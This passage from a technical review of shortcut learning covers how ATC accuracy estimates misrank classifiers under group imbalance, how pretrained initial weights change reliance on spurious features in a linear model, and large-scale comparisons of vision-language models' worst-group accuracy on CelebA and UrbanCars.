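ATC underestimates the error every time. It also ranks the worst classifier, which gets nearly the whole minority group wrong, slightly ahead of the one with σ = 1. This happens because confident minority errors lie above the threshold, and unclear majority examples fall below it instead. At σ = 1, ATC flags 4.1% of the majority group, of which the classifier gets only 1.8% wrong.

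In the separable toy model, a misclassified minority example always has lower confidence than any majority example. Yu and colleagues suspect the opposite on CelebA, where networks trained with ERM may label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. That would fit the overlapping model, but they do not report confidences by group. The evidence shows that an error-free majority is an unrealistic assumption for CelebA and gives good reason to doubt symmetry, but it does not show how much each violation contributes to the poor rankings. One could find out by counting the confident errors and the unconfident correct answers in each group.

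### Pretrained models

Most of the networks in these comparisons started from pretrained weights, while the theory of statistical skew assumes that training starts at zero. The exact solution for the four-point dataset shows what difference this makes in a linear model. With B = 1 and the exponential loss, the two scores become

s_maj = ln(exp(s_maj(0)) + 2pt), s_min = ln(exp(s_min(0)) + 2(1 − p)t),

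where s_maj(0) and s_min(0) are the scores before fine-tuning. Suppose pretraining has already produced a weight of 5 on the animal and 0 on the background. The table compares the relative weight β for p = 0.9.

| Training time t | β, starting from zero weights | β, starting from weights (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

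A classifier with a good starting point relies less on the shortcut early in fine-tuning, but this advantage fades because the spurious weight approaches the same limit of 1.10 from any starting point. A pretrained classifier may therefore rely more on the shortcut after long fine-tuning on biased data than after a short run, whereas a classifier that starts from zero weights relies on it less after a long run.

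Better pretraining seems to improve worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that it rose consistently when they pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet instead of the ordinary one, and rose again with a still larger collection of images. Supervised pretraining also usually did better than self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. Pretraining can affect accuracy estimates too. On PACS, Yu and colleagues found that ATC ranked networks better when the networks started from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, than when they started from supervised weights.

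Pretraining on large datasets has not stopped models from relying on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 spurious patterns found in realistic tasks. Even the best models of that time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved accuracy on patterns the models had not seen during fine-tuning, but overall performance fell. Further training can therefore change how much such models depend on shortcuts, though these results do not show how that dependence arose.

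#### Model size and training data

In a much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. Without fine-tuning, each model classified images by comparing them with short descriptions of the possible answers. The paper reports ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on UrbanCars, which has two planted shortcuts. The table gives rank correlations across the models, then the average effect of a larger model when the model family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the model divides an image) stayed the same.

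| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Matched comparisons, larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

On CelebA, larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, but the advantage disappeared in the matched comparisons, where 16 of the 26 differences were negative. The raw correlation was misleading, possibly because the larger models had better training data. The UrbanCars result is less clear than its average suggests, since 12 of the differences were positive and 13 were negative.

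Sarridis and colleagues also report that models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the averages cover different models, so architecture could explain part of it. Better evidence comes from seven sets of comparisons that changed the dataset but kept the model family, resolution and patch size fixed. These also tended to favor larger and curated datasets.

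High overall accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness to the two planted shortcuts. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Some of this variation may not come from the shortcuts. The wording of the descriptions can make a model favor one answer, which works like an offset in a linear classifier. A model that classified nearly every car as a truck would have a very low worst-group accuracy even if it ignored the background. Detecting reliance on the background requires comparing groups that contain the same kind of car against different backgrounds.

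Comparisons of existing models can therefore show that failures are common and identify the design choices associated with them. Matching removes some alternative explanations, but models of different sizes may still differ in other ways, such as how long they trained. Such comparisons are even less able to show what in training causes the failures. The theory makes predictions about the number of distinct minority examples, the length of training and p, but p is unknown for models trained on billions of images from the web. For instance, lower worst-group accuracy in larger models would fit the theory of overparameterization, but it could also arise if larger models learned more of the associations in their training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments like the one with duplicated majority images, in which researchers change one property of the pretraining data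 and retrain the model.
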